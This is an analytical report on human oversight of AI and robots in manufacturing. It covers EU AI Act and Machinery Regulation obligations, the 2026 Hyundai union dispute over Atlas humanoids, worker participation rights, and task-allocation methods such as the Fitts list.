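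The AI Act provisions that now apply directly to high-risk AI in machines are the classification rule in Article 6(1), a provision on real-world testing, and a group of amending and final provisions. Articles 14 and 26 no longer apply directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it makes under powers given by Parliament and the Council. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own rules start for high-risk AI in other products.

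The matching covers only part of the AI Act. Recital 42 of the omnibus lists the provisions to carry over as Chapter III, Section 2, which contains Article 14, and Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73, on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The binding text in Article 3 of the omnibus has the same list. Neither list includes Article 26, which belongs to Section 3 of Chapter III.

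This omission arises because the Machinery Regulation binds the firms that make, import and sell machines, and places few duties on employers who only use them. But nobody has moved the employer's duties elsewhere. From August 2028 manufacturers will have to build machines that an overseer can override, but no EU rule on AI will require the factory to appoint an overseer with the authority to do so.

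General work-safety law fills part of the gap. The EU's Framework Directive of 1989 (89/391/EEC) requires employers to assess risks, train workers, and consult them on how new technology will affect their safety and health. Employers must also adapt the work to the individual, in particular to reduce monotonous work and work at a predetermined rate. A worker who leaves her post because of serious and imminent danger must not suffer for it. The directive on work equipment (2009/104/EC) requires machines to be suitable for the job.

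An employer who carried out these duties conscientiously would come close to meeting Article 26 of the AI Act. But the directives let the employer decide who oversees the AI, how much authority that person has, and whether they may overrule it when nobody is in immediate danger. Unlike Article 26, they also do not require the employer to suspend an AI system that may present a risk and inform its provider.

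Timing is another weak point. The omnibus removed machinery from Section A immediately, but the replacement rules do not exist yet. Parliament and Council have two months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that period by two more. The Commission therefore needs to finish the act by early spring 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. If it is late, Article 14 will not apply to machinery in the meantime.

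According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, lawmakers meant to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but the effect will depend on the delegated acts. The omnibus requires the new rules to "reflect" the AI Act and to give a consistent level of protection. This allows the Commission to reword Article 14 for machines, and it could drop clauses it considers already covered by the Machinery Regulation.

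Industry mainly wanted to avoid proving the same thing twice. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), a British government paper written because the Machinery Regulation applies in Northern Ireland, attributes the preservation of existing assessment routes to industry feedback. It also records calls to make clear that household appliances and general automation features fall outside the high-risk rules. More than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause on the high-risk rules in general, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

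Trade unions had already been pressing for more law governing employers, and in December 2022 the European Trade Union Confederation called for a separate EU directive on algorithmic systems at work. That demand predates the machinery change and is much broader, but the change strengthens the case for it, because Article 26 was the part of the AI Act that would have bound employers who use AI-equipped machines.

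### What the Machinery Regulation itself requires

The Machinery Regulation has its own rules on software and learning machines, and these apply from 20 January 2027 whatever happens to the delegated acts. They are in Annex III of the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, which is separate from the AI Act's Annex III.

Control systems must be built so that faults, logic errors and reasonably foreseeable human mistakes do not lead to hazardous situations. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A robot that learns to save time by passing closer to people would break this rule, and so would a controller that let a shift leader raise the robot's speed beyond the assessed limit.

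Further rules apply to machines that are designed to work with some autonomy and have "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that develops through learning. The control system must keep such a machine within its defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times so that it stays safe. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards from the way the machine is meant to evolve, as far as these are foreseeable at the time of sale.

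The machine must also be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, kept for one year, and a log of interventions and safety-software versions, kept for five years. These records serve only to prove conformity to an authority that gives reasons for its request. The regulation gives a works council no right to see them when it investigates a near miss.

The regulation introduces a supervisor for self-driving mobile machines, such as transport robots that carry parts between halls. According to *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary by the European farm-machinery association CEMA, the machine sends the supervisor information and alerts, and the supervisor can stop it, restart it in autonomous mode or bring it to a safe position. This is almost purely human-on-the-loop oversight. The machine must also travel safely within a defined area, using either physical borders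 or obstacle detection.

Some of the Machinery Regulation's most useful provisions for oversight are in its section on ergonomics. Designers must reduce fatigue and psychological stress to the minimum possible, taking account of principles that include avoiding a work rate set by the machine and avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine should also communicate its planned actions and the reasons for them to operators in a comprehensible way. A manufacturer whose main safeguard is a person watching a screen all night would therefore have trouble complying with the Regulation even before the AI requirements apply.

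These rules overlap with clauses (a) and (e) of Article 14, on monitoring and stopping. They contain little on automation bias (clause (b)) or the freedom to disregard the AI's output (clause (d)), so the delegated acts most need to add these two clauses.

### Four systems and the rules for each

A vision system in a robot cell may use a camera and a learned model to slow or stop the robot when someone comes near. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives a nearly identical system as an example of a safety component. The second condition, outside assessment, depends on Annex I of the Machinery Regulation. Part A covers safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, which an outside body must always assess. Part B covers people-detecting devices in general, which manufacturers may assess themselves if they follow a suitable harmonised standard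 (a European technical standard with legal effect).

The annex does not settle whether a model trained once and then frozen counts as self-evolving. The answer affects the cost of certification but probably not the classification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) states that a manufacturer's choice of self-assessment does not stop a system from being high-risk. Recital 20 of the omnibus, written for Section A products, is consistent with that reading.

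The omnibus added three paragraphs to Article 6, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and two of them apply to quality-control cameras. Under Article 6(1a), a system used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, automation or similar functions is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety (Article 6(1b)). A camera used to find scratches in car paint is therefore not high-risk.

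A camera that looks for cracks in seat brackets is a harder case. A missed crack could injure a passenger, so there is a good argument that Article 6(1b) applies, but that would meet only the first condition. According to the British memorandum, the second condition means that machines outside Annex I of the Machinery Regulation cannot be high-risk under Article 6(1). An ordinary inspection station is not on that list. The press cell probably isn't either, because the list covers metal presses that people load or unload by hand, and a robot serves this one. On that reading, EU AI law does not require the factory to give its operator any of the abilities in Article 14, even though the model's mistakes could kill someone.

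**Software that allocates tasks by workers' behaviour.** Suppose a plant's software gives the better-paid welding jobs to people with high output and few refusals. Annex III of the AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, covers systems that allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". The European Commission's *Employment*, a set of draft examples, classifies a shift scheduler that ranks workers by punctuality, customer ratings and declined shifts as high-risk because it affects their pay and access to good work.

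Some Annex III systems are exempt from the high-risk rules because they perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, as the law firm Faegre Drinker explains in *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*. Scoring a welder's reliability is profiling, so Articles 14 and 26 apply in full to a system that does this from 2 December 2027. The machinery change does not affect this because the system is high-risk under Annex III.

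The rules exempt systems that were on the market before that date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 39 of the omnibus extends this exemption to new copies of the same model. A plant could therefore buy software in 2029 that has not changed since 2027, and neither the plant nor its supplier would have to comply with Article 14 or 26.

A scheduler that uses no personal data normally falls outside Annex III, because it does not allocate tasks by workers' behaviour or traits. It orders jobs by due date, set-up time and machine availability, and treats every worker as interchangeable. The Commission's closest example is a desk-booking tool, which is out of scope because it organises workplace resources without allocating tasks or evaluating workers. The match is imperfect, since a job scheduler does determine what people do next. If it also set their hours, someone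 could argue that it affects the terms of their employment, which Annex III covers separately.

| System | High-risk? | Main rules | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision system that detects people | Yes | Machinery Regulation, plus AI requirements by delegated act | 20 January 2027; AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| Camera that checks paint | No | Machinery Regulation, for the machine as a whole | 20 January 2027 |
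| Software that allocates tasks by behaviour | Yes | AI Act, including Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027, except for unchanged older models |
| Scheduler without personal data | Normally no | Work-safety and consultation law; AI literacy duty | Already in force |

The literacy duty in the last row comes from Article 4 of the AI Act. Since July 2026, the article has required firms to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee any particular level. On a literal reading, the omnibus removes even this duty for high-risk AI in machines. The duty would then cover the people who use the scheduler but not those who rely on the camera to stop the robot. Work-safety law still requires training for those who rely on the camera.

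Annex III of the AI Act addresses unfair treatment of individuals, which a scheduler avoids if it treats everybody identically. The scheduler may still dictate the pace and sequence of everyone's day, and workers have no right under the Act to override it. In 2017 the EESC put workers' say over their jobs at the centre of human-in-command, but workers have to rely on consultation rights and collective bargaining to get it.

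### The objection that oversight does not work

These rules depend on people being able to do what the law assigns to them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) compared 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms with research on how people use such tools. He concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight the policies require. They follow bad advice, overrule good advice, and often misjudge the quality of an algorithm's output.

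Green's second and more serious charge is that a policy of human oversight lets an agency adopt a faulty algorithm and present the person overseeing it as the safeguard. That person then takes the blame when the algorithm fails. Green proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and then show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The EDPS (2025) also warned that many common assumptions about how people monitor automated decisions are too optimistic.

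Green wrote about government decisions, such as those on bail and benefits, where the right answer may stay unknown for years. Some factory tasks are easier to oversee because the result can be checked quickly. A cracked bracket, for example, can be examined under a microscope the same day. But the mechanism he describes would apply equally in a plant, and clause (b) of Article 14 is a good example of the weakness. A person can be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it, and a provider could nominally meet the clause with a warning in the manual.

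The best reply relies on the word "effectively" in Article 14(1). If oversight must be effective, a person who cannot catch the system's errors does not satisfy the law, whatever is in the documentation. The task of defining and measuring effectiveness has fallen largely to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Their draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the Commission has cited a finished standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Following a draft, which the prefix "pr" denotes, creates no such presumption.

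The standards are late, and Parliament and Council cited their absence as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules in July 2026. Machine builders may use AI Act standards until machinery has its own, but EUROGIP noted in August that no harmonised standards on AI were yet available under the Machinery Regulation. The reply to Green therefore depends mostly on standards that are not yet available.

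The quality of the reply depends on the kind of test a standard requires. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. At the press cell, a checklist would record that there is a stop button, a screen and a training certificate. In an experiment, testers would slip mislabelled brackets into normal production and count how many the operators catch.

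To show with 95 per cent confidence that its operators catch more than 90 per cent of such faults, a factory would have to run the experiment with 29 planted faults and no misses. Operators who caught only 90 per cent would catch 29 in a row less than five times in a hundred. Showing that they catch more than 99 per cent would take 299 faults, again without a miss. For one cell that is a few shifts' work, but a provider with forty customers would have to decide whose operators to test, at what hour and at what speed. Rested engineers in the provider's own workshop would probably do better than one operator at four in the morning, and the Machinery Regulation does not oblige the factory to repeat the trial with its own staff.

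## Deciding whether to deploy humanoid robots in car plants

The first question of human-in-command is whether to use a system at all. EU law largely leaves that decision to the firm, and in most companies management makes it alone. In 2026 workers at Hyundai Motor, South Korea's largest carmaker, demanded a share in the decision two years before the first humanoid robots were due to start work.

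A humanoid robot has roughly the shape and reach of a person, so it can use workstations, shelves and trolleys built for people, whereas a conventional robot arm needs a cell designed around it. Carmakers hope a humanoid could take over a single job on an existing line without rebuilding, and the people who do those jobs fear being replaced this way.

### The dispute at Hyundai

Hyundai Motor Group owns Boston Dynamics, the American company that developed the Atlas humanoid. In January 2026 the group presented Atlas at the CES technology show. It planned to be able to build 30,000 robots a year in the United States by 2028 and to use them at Metaplant, its new car factory in Georgia.

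On 22 January the Hyundai branch of the Korean Metal Workers' Union said in its newsletter that no robot could enter a workplace without an agreement between labour and management. *현대차 노조, 아틀라스 제동…“노사 합의 없인 1대도 안돼* (김, 2026) reports that the union expected a shock to employment and objected that the company was acting alone. The union also complained that two Korean plants were already short of work because Hyundai had moved production to Georgia.

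The union backed this up with a calculation. Staffing one position around the clock takes three workers, who cost 300 million won a year at an average salary of 100 million won (about $70,000), whereas a robot costs only its upkeep once the company has bought it. This overstates the saving, because Hyundai's Korean plants run two shifts and a robot would therefore replace at most two workers. A robot working at half their speed would save one salary a year. At an assumed price of 200 million won, it would still pay for itself in about two years, leaving aside upkeep, so the union's fear does not depend on robots becoming as fast as people.

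Wage talks opened on 6 May and broke down in June. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, reported that more than 86 per cent of the union's roughly 40,000 members voted to strike in the ballot on 24 June. The 92 per cent reported by Stan (2026), in *Hyundai robot strike*, is probably the share of votes cast. By the time of the ballot, the union was asking for "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI".

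Stan described this demand as a veto over the robots, while Pearl (2026), in *A South Korean Labor Union Is in Revolt Over Robots*, thought the union wanted a deal to cushion their arrival. The demand's wording supports Pearl's reading, because a company can guarantee everyone's job and still install as many robots as it likes. In January the union had gone further and claimed a say over whether robots come in at all.

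In early July, Hyundai and its union came close to a special accord under which the company would consult the union on AI, electric-car plants and batteries, according to 이데일리's *현대차 노사 '미래 협약'…AI·배터리·공장 운영까지 노조와 협의한다* (2026). But the union went on strike a week later, stopping work 15 times between 13 July and 21 August for a total of 60 hours. The last stoppage was its first full-day strike in ten years. Industry sources put the lost sales at more than 2.3 trillion won, while Hyundai estimated more than 1 trillion won, according to Lee's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026).

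Robots had been part of the dispute at Hyundai since January, but they were probably not what kept it going through August. Many headlines presented the strikes as a revolt against robots, which Hyundai denied in July. The company pointed out that Atlas would start only in the United States, in 2028, and that the union's current demands concerned pay and conditions (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*). *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026) listed the main points of dispute as pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers.

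### What the union obtained

Hyundai and its union reached a deal on 25 August, agreeing that physical AI (AI that controls machines such as robots) was essential to the company's future. Hyundai promised to "transparently share information on new projects" and their implementation, and both sides promised to respond jointly to changes in the industry, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). The announced terms give the union information and some consultation, but no veto.

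Hyundai also agreed to hire 200 technical workers in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028. In *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, 권 and 황 (2026) cite an interpretation that the deal was a trade between the pace of change in the factories and job security. Union members approved it with 61.55 per cent of the votes cast, or 48.4 per cent of the whole membership. They voted on pay, hiring and technology as one package, so the result is weak evidence of their opinion of robots.

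Hyundai has gone ahead with its plan, announcing in September that a centre in Georgia for training Atlas was in full operation. Lee (2026) reports in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* that about 25,000 Atlas robots are planned for Hyundai and Kia lines worldwide. Under an October roadmap described by 권 (2026) in *공급망 구축부터 고난도 작업까지···2030 아틀라스 청사진 나왔다*, Atlas is due to start work at the US plant in 2028 and assemble parts by 2030. The Korean union does not bargain for the workers in Georgia. By the time Atlas reaches a Korean plant, Hyundai will have built the robots, trained them and run them for some time, so a refusal will cost the company far more than it would have in January 2026.

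A dispute at Hyundai suggests that the union's practical power lies in the staffing talks held before each new model is built, when managers and elected shop-floor delegates negotiate how many people the line needs. These talks had stalled at the Genesis line in Ulsan, and on 2 November the company sent in a G80 hybrid test car without waiting for a result. The line stopped, and within about an hour managers announced that nobody in the department would be paid during the stoppage. 최 (2026) reported in *현대차 울산 제네시스 생산라인 멈춰⋯신차 투입 두고 노사 충돌* that the company blamed the delegates for refusing to negotiate and the union blamed the company for acting alone. The line restarted the next afternoon after Hyundai put the test car on hold and agreed to talk about staffing, according to 김 (2026) in *현대차 울산공장 제네시스 생산라인, 이틀 만에 재가동*.

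No robot was involved, but a humanoid that takes over a workstation also changes how many people the line needs. If Hyundai brings Atlas to Ulsan, the delegates could probably delay its deployment in the same way, whatever the terms of the August deal.

### What humanoids can do on a car line

Google DeepMind announced a new AI model for robots in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November 2026. In a proof of concept, a humanoid running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration would be, because the robot handled real parts in a real plant.

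A production manager would still need to know what happens in the other 4 per cent. If the figure applies to single picks and a robot makes one every 30 seconds, it fails about five times an hour. Twelve robots would then keep one person busy without a break, assuming each failure takes a minute to fix. Errors also add up when a robot packs kits. With ten parts in a kit and a 4 per cent chance of error on each, only about two kits in three would be complete.

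The number of attempts matters too. If the robot succeeded 24 times out of 25, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to almost 100 per cent, whereas 960 successes out of 1,000 would narrow the range to about 95 to 97 per cent. A success rate also does not show whether the robot keeps pace with the line, how often it breaks down, or whether people can safely work beside it.

Longer use answers some of these questions. The American robot maker Figure reported in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* (2025) that its humanoid had run for over 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. The targets were to place more than 99 per cent of the parts correctly in every shift and to need no human intervention. The robot's forearm failed more often than any other component, which a short trial might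 not have revealed. But the robot did only one task with a few kinds of part, and a robot that can do that task may be useless at other stations in the same plant.

A plant therefore has to decide separately for each task whether to use humanoids. It could set the maximum number of interventions per shift and the minimum speed in advance, run the robot for three months, and then decide. Countries' laws differ on who may set those limits and judge the result.

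### Veto, consultation or information

In June 2020 the main European employers' associations and the European Trade Union Confederation signed the *European Social Partners Framework Agreement on Digitalisation*. One of its four topics is AI and "the human in control principle", under which people should keep control over machines and AI at work. AI systems should be safe, fair and transparent. A worker affected by an AI system's decision, such as one on promotion or dismissal, can ask for a person to intervene.

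These conditions mostly concern how a system behaves once a firm has it. The agreement addresses whether to adopt one through a process in which managers and worker representatives jointly explore a technology, survey its effects, agree on a strategy, take measures and review them. This early consultation goes further than the AI Act's duty to inform workers. But the signatories left it to their national members to carry out the agreement and provided no way of settling a disagreement, so managers can still order the robots over workers' objections.

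German works councils, which employees elect to represent them, have stronger rights under the Works Constitution Act. Since 2021 the act has expressly required employers to inform the council about planned uses of AI and to consult it early enough to take its suggestions into account. The council may also have an expert assess the AI at the employer's expense.

The employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each and a neutral chair decides. This rule would very likely apply to a humanoid, because it navigates with cameras and may record everyone near it. The council's strongest right over a humanoid would then come from the robot's cameras rather than from the jobs it takes over. The right has limits, and in January 2024 the Hamburg Labour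 Court refused to let a works council stop employees from using ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see the data.

Another part of the act covers jobs. A company with more than 20 employees must negotiate with the council over whether, when and how to introduce a fundamentally new production method if it could seriously disadvantage the workforce. Human-in-command oversight involves almost exactly the same three decisions. The council cannot force an agreement on them, but it can generally force a social plan, which compensates workers for their losses.

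In South Korea, workplaces with 30 or more employees must have a labour-management council, and the employer must consult it on new machinery and technology. Bargaining gives workers more power than consultation because a union can back its demands with a strike. Korean courts had generally treated restructuring as a management decision and strikes against it as unlawful. An amendment to the trade union act, in force since 10 March 2026, allows disputes over management decisions that affect working conditions, and a plan to replace workers with robots could well qualify. A union can make such a plan expensive by striking, but it has no legal power to forbid it.

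| Route | Say over whether robots come in | Say over the effects on workers | If the sides disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 framework agreement | Consultation | Consultation | Management decides, within national law |
| German works council, if the robot can monitor workers | Agreement required | Agreement on monitoring and data | A conciliation board decides |
| German works council, if production changes fundamentally | Negotiation without a veto | Enforceable compensation | Management decides on the change, the board on compensation |
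| Korean bargaining | No legal veto, but a possible strike | Whatever the parties agree | The stronger side prevails |
| Hyundai's deal of August 2026 | Information and a promise to respond jointly | 500 new hires | Not settled |

### Who should decide

Managers have a reasonable case for keeping the decision. Hyundai's operating profit fell by 30.8 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 after the United States imposed tariffs, and Chinese carmakers are gaining ground. If every plant could block robots, the company might fall years behind its competitors. However, Hyundai announced its plan two years before the first robots were to start work, which leaves plenty of time to negotiate. The need for speed is a better argument against requiring consent for small changes, such as moving a robot to another shelf, than against requiring it for deployment.

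The shareholders also lose their money if the robots fail. Economists describe a "hold-up" problem, in which a firm invests less because others can demand a share of the returns once it has paid for the equipment. A union with a veto could demand such a share by consenting only in exchange for higher bonuses.

Under South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act, executives who neglect their safety duties can go to prison if a worker dies as a result. It seems unfair to hold them responsible for a decision that somebody else controls, which mainly supports their right to refuse a dangerous robot and gives them no reason to install one that the workers consider dangerous.

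Workers know things about the job that planners miss. Someone who packs parts all day knows which boxes arrive crushed and how often she has to reach into the rack to free a stuck part. Managers can get automation badly wrong without such knowledge. In April 2018 Elon Musk called excessive automation at Tesla his own mistake, after the company had removed a network of conveyor belts that did not work. Control over the investment did not guarantee good judgement, though this does not prove that Tesla's workers would have chosen better.

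Workers also bear risks that they cannot spread the way shareholders can by investing in many companies. A welder usually has one job, and the robot beside her could injure her. This is a strong reason to give workers a binding say over where humanoids work, at what speed and with how many people, but a weaker reason to let one union branch decide whether a group with factories on several continents builds robots at all.

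### What happens when workers have a say

In *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023) found that workplaces with employee representation were more likely to use advanced technologies such as robots. They used a survey of more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries, and the result held after they allowed for other differences between the workplaces. This suggests that worker participation does not mainly block technology, but it is a correlation, and well-run firms may be more likely to have both.

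The German evidence is more mixed. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019), in *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, found that works councils were associated with less digital equipment overall, but with more of it where many employees did physically demanding work. Councils may well welcome a machine that lifts heavy parts but resist one that only saves wages. Much of the work on a car line is physically demanding, so Hyundai might win more support by first using the robots for jobs that hurt workers' backs.

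A German reform provides the best test of the hold-up argument. Stock corporations founded before August 1994 had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, while many of those founded later did not. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) compared the two groups in *Labor in the Boardroom* and found that worker representation did not reduce investment and may have increased it. But a third of the seats is a minority, and a union that could stop every robot would have much more power to hold up an investment.

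Participation may also protect some workers better than others. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found that in Germany between 1994 and 2014, workers already employed in industries that adopted robots mostly kept a job with their employer, often in a different role. The loss of manufacturing jobs mainly affected young people, whom the factories no longer hired. Hyundai's union obtained 500 new jobs for such people, who had no vote on the deal.

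## Two design methods for dividing tasks, the Fitts list and KOMPASS

Once a firm has decided to buy a robot, it must decide which tasks the robot will do and which will stay with people. Engineers usually do this on paper, before the production line is built. The EU Guidelines called for human-centred design principles but did not explain which ones. Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, offers two more specific methods. With the Fitts list, a designer compares people and machines task by task. With KOMPASS, a Swiss method, a design team also examines the kind of job the person ends up with.

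Both methods fit into the same basic procedure, which *Human‐Machine Function Allocation in Manufacturing Systems* (Johnson and Offodile, 1991) describes as matching what a person or machine can do with what the work requires. The designer breaks the work into tasks, drafts a division of them between people and machines, and looks for faults in it. The Usability Body of Knowledge, an online guide for designers, recommends assessing the draft by safety, performance, cost, job satisfaction and several other factors, then revising and reassessing it.

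Machine tending, or keeping a machine supplied with work, is a common first job for a robot. In a hypothetical workshop, one operator tends a computer-controlled lathe that bores valve bodies. Every 90 seconds she takes out a finished part, clamps in a new casting and starts the next cycle. She measures each bore and types in a correction when the size drifts as the cutting tool wears. She also clears tangled chips, sets the lathe up for new parts and chooses the order of the day's batches. The firm wants to add a cobot (a robot arm built to work beside people), a measuring station and scheduling software.

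### Fitts's comparison

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues wrote a research plan for American air traffic control, and had to consider what controllers should still do as their equipment improved. The plan, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), listed six abilities in which people seemed better than the machines of the day and five in which the machines seemed better.

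| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Reacting fast, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Recognising patterns in what they see or hear | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and working flexibly | Holding information briefly, then erasing all of it |
| Remembering a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
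| Inductive reasoning, from particular cases to a general rule | Doing many things at once |
| Judgement | |

Later writers nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", and derived from it the rule that each task should go to the human or the machine, whichever does it better.

The rule is quick to apply to the lathe. Loading is repetitive, so it goes to the cobot. Measuring a bore is routine and working out the correction is calculation, so the station and its software do both. Software can also calculate the order of the batches from due dates and set-up times. The operator still deals with the chips, the set-ups and anything unusual, such as a casting with a strange surface. She also picks castings out of a jumbled crate and puts them in the cobot's tray, because picking them out takes pattern recognition.

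Fitts and his colleagues were more cautious than the rule. They wrote that they could not foresee what machines would be able to do, and they left costs and training largely aside. They also warned that people who mainly watch machines become bored and inattentive. Human tasks should therefore be active and interesting in themselves, and machines should generally monitor people rather than the other way round. The full report thus gives a designer reason to doubt the lathe cell, where the operator mostly fills a tray and waits for trouble.

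### Three objections

In 1963, Nehemiah Jordan objected to comparing people with machines at all. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reports that he accepted the facts in the list as correct. But to make the comparison, a designer has to describe the person's work in terms that also fit a machine, such as speed, force and error rate. Once that description is exact enough, engineers can build a machine that does the work better, so the comparison leads them to replace the person.

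Jordan saw people and machines as complementary because people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible. The cobot will load 500 castings the same way, even if somebody has filled the tray with the wrong ones. The operator's movements vary from one casting to the next, but she would probably notice the mistake at the first or second part. A designer who considers only whether the operator or the cobot loads better will miss the value of having both.

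In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argued that automation transforms the work instead of replacing one piece of it, so people have to adapt their skills and routines. In the lathe cell, the operator used to learn how the tool was wearing by handling and measuring every part. When the station takes over the measuring, she loses the experience she needs to judge an odd casting, a task the comparison left to her. She also gets new tasks that the comparison did not include, such as cleaning the station's sensor and restarting the cobot after it drops a part.

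Dekker and Woods wanted designers to stop asking "who does what" and work out how people and automation can get along together. This goes too far, because the firm still has to decide whether to order a measuring station, and someone has to specify what it will do. Gavan Lintern similarly replied that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously abandon task allocation.

The remaining complaint is that comparison ends in leftover allocation, where designers automate everything they can and give people the rest. The two differ in principle, because comparison leaves a task with a person if a machine can do it only badly, but the difference shrinks as machines improve. Sheridan, in *Automation as alien*, calls the list well out of date because sensors and computers now exceed people in many of the abilities that Fitts credited to them. For example, a vision system can already pick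 castings out of a crate, so filling the tray could move to the cobot next year. The rule never requires the designer to check whether the operator's remaining tasks add up to a reasonable job.

Comparing people with machines to divide tasks can even produce an impossible job. Grote, Waefler and colleagues (2002), in *The Theoretical Rationale of the STSD Tool*, point out that engineers often automate a process because people cannot control it well enough, and then ask a person to supervise the automation in real time. Someone who was too slow to control the process is probably also too slow to catch the automation's mistakes.

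*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises Fitts's whole programme as an effort to make people perform as reliably as the machines they were up against, through training, design and automation. This is only partly fair, because Morris Viteles, who wrote the foreword to the 1951 report, endorsed the opposite principle, that engineers should fit machines to people.

### The case for keeping the list

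De Winter and Dodou defended the list as a scientific theory, judging it by six criteria: plausibility, explanatory adequacy, interpretability, simplicity, descriptive adequacy and generalisability. In their reading, its central claim is that automation makes sense where the machine outperforms people and little sense elsewhere. They found that this matched practice in aviation, robotics and driving, where machines had mostly taken over the routine work and people still did the diagnosis and planning.

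They also argued that the alternatives are worse. Detailed models of task allocation tend to work only in narrow settings. One model calculated how much time to leave between messages to a driver, based on the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road. Theories about complementarity are broader, but designers cannot use them to decide whether to automate a particular task, and they are hard to disprove. The 1951 report also predicted that people would lose skills they seldom used and would struggle to take over from a failed machine, decades before Lisanne Bainbridge made such "ironies of automation" famous.

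This defends the report's reputation more than it defends the list as a design method. De Winter and Dodou treat the list as an explanation of decisions that engineers have already made, and explicitly not as a guide for making new ones. The list could explain those decisions accurately even if they were bad. Yet a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used allocation technique, so people do use it as a guide. Fitts wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap by making a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

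Part of the defence is also out of date. In 2011 it was reasonable to argue that the list still held because people remained in charge of recognising patterns, reasoning inductively and improvising. Learned models now do much of the pattern recognition and inductive reasoning, and the humanoid on the Mercedes-Benz lines picked and packed parts in a working factory.

### A test with a robot arm

In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) tested the list on blending, which means grinding damage off a surface, such as an aircraft fan blade, without cutting into the undamaged metal around it. A person and a robot held the same tool. By the list's reasoning, the person should steer it to the damage, because that takes perception and judgement, and the robot should press it down, because it can apply a steady force.

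In a laboratory at Delft University of Technology, a robot arm held a tool with handlebars over a flat screen under clear plastic. Damage appeared on the screen as black rectangles, which faded as the tool pressed on them. Forces below 5 newtons had no effect, and forces above 40 newtons worked no faster than 40. Pressing on a clean area created new damage, which the researchers called overblending. In each trial, participants had to clear three rectangles as quickly and with as little overblending as possible.

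Twenty-six people aged 22 to 42 took part, 22 of them men. Each completed five trials under each of the four possible divisions, for a total of 520. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour one division. When the robot both steered and pressed, the participant supervised it. The researchers had programmed the robot to stray off the damage at fixed points, and the participant had to press a button promptly to prevent overblending.

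The researchers measured time and overblending. They also used questionnaires to ask people how useful and satisfying each arrangement was, how heavy the workload was, and how much autonomy, competence, usefulness and engagement they felt.

| Who steers | Who presses | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | Greatest sense of autonomy, but physically demanding |
| Person | Robot | Best accepted overall; less physical effort than working by hand, but no better performance |
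| Robot | Person | Most frustrating and least satisfying; more overblending than when the roles were reversed |
| Robot | Robot | Fastest and least physically demanding; little sense of autonomy, usefulness or engagement |

Comparing the two mixed divisions is the fairest test, and the result supports the list. Participants strongly preferred steering while the robot pressed, and felt more useful and less frustrated when they did so. They also overblended less, though the evidence for this is weaker. If the two divisions were equal, chance would produce a difference that large about once in 25 experiments. Completion times were similar, and mental demand did not differ clearly between any of the four divisions.

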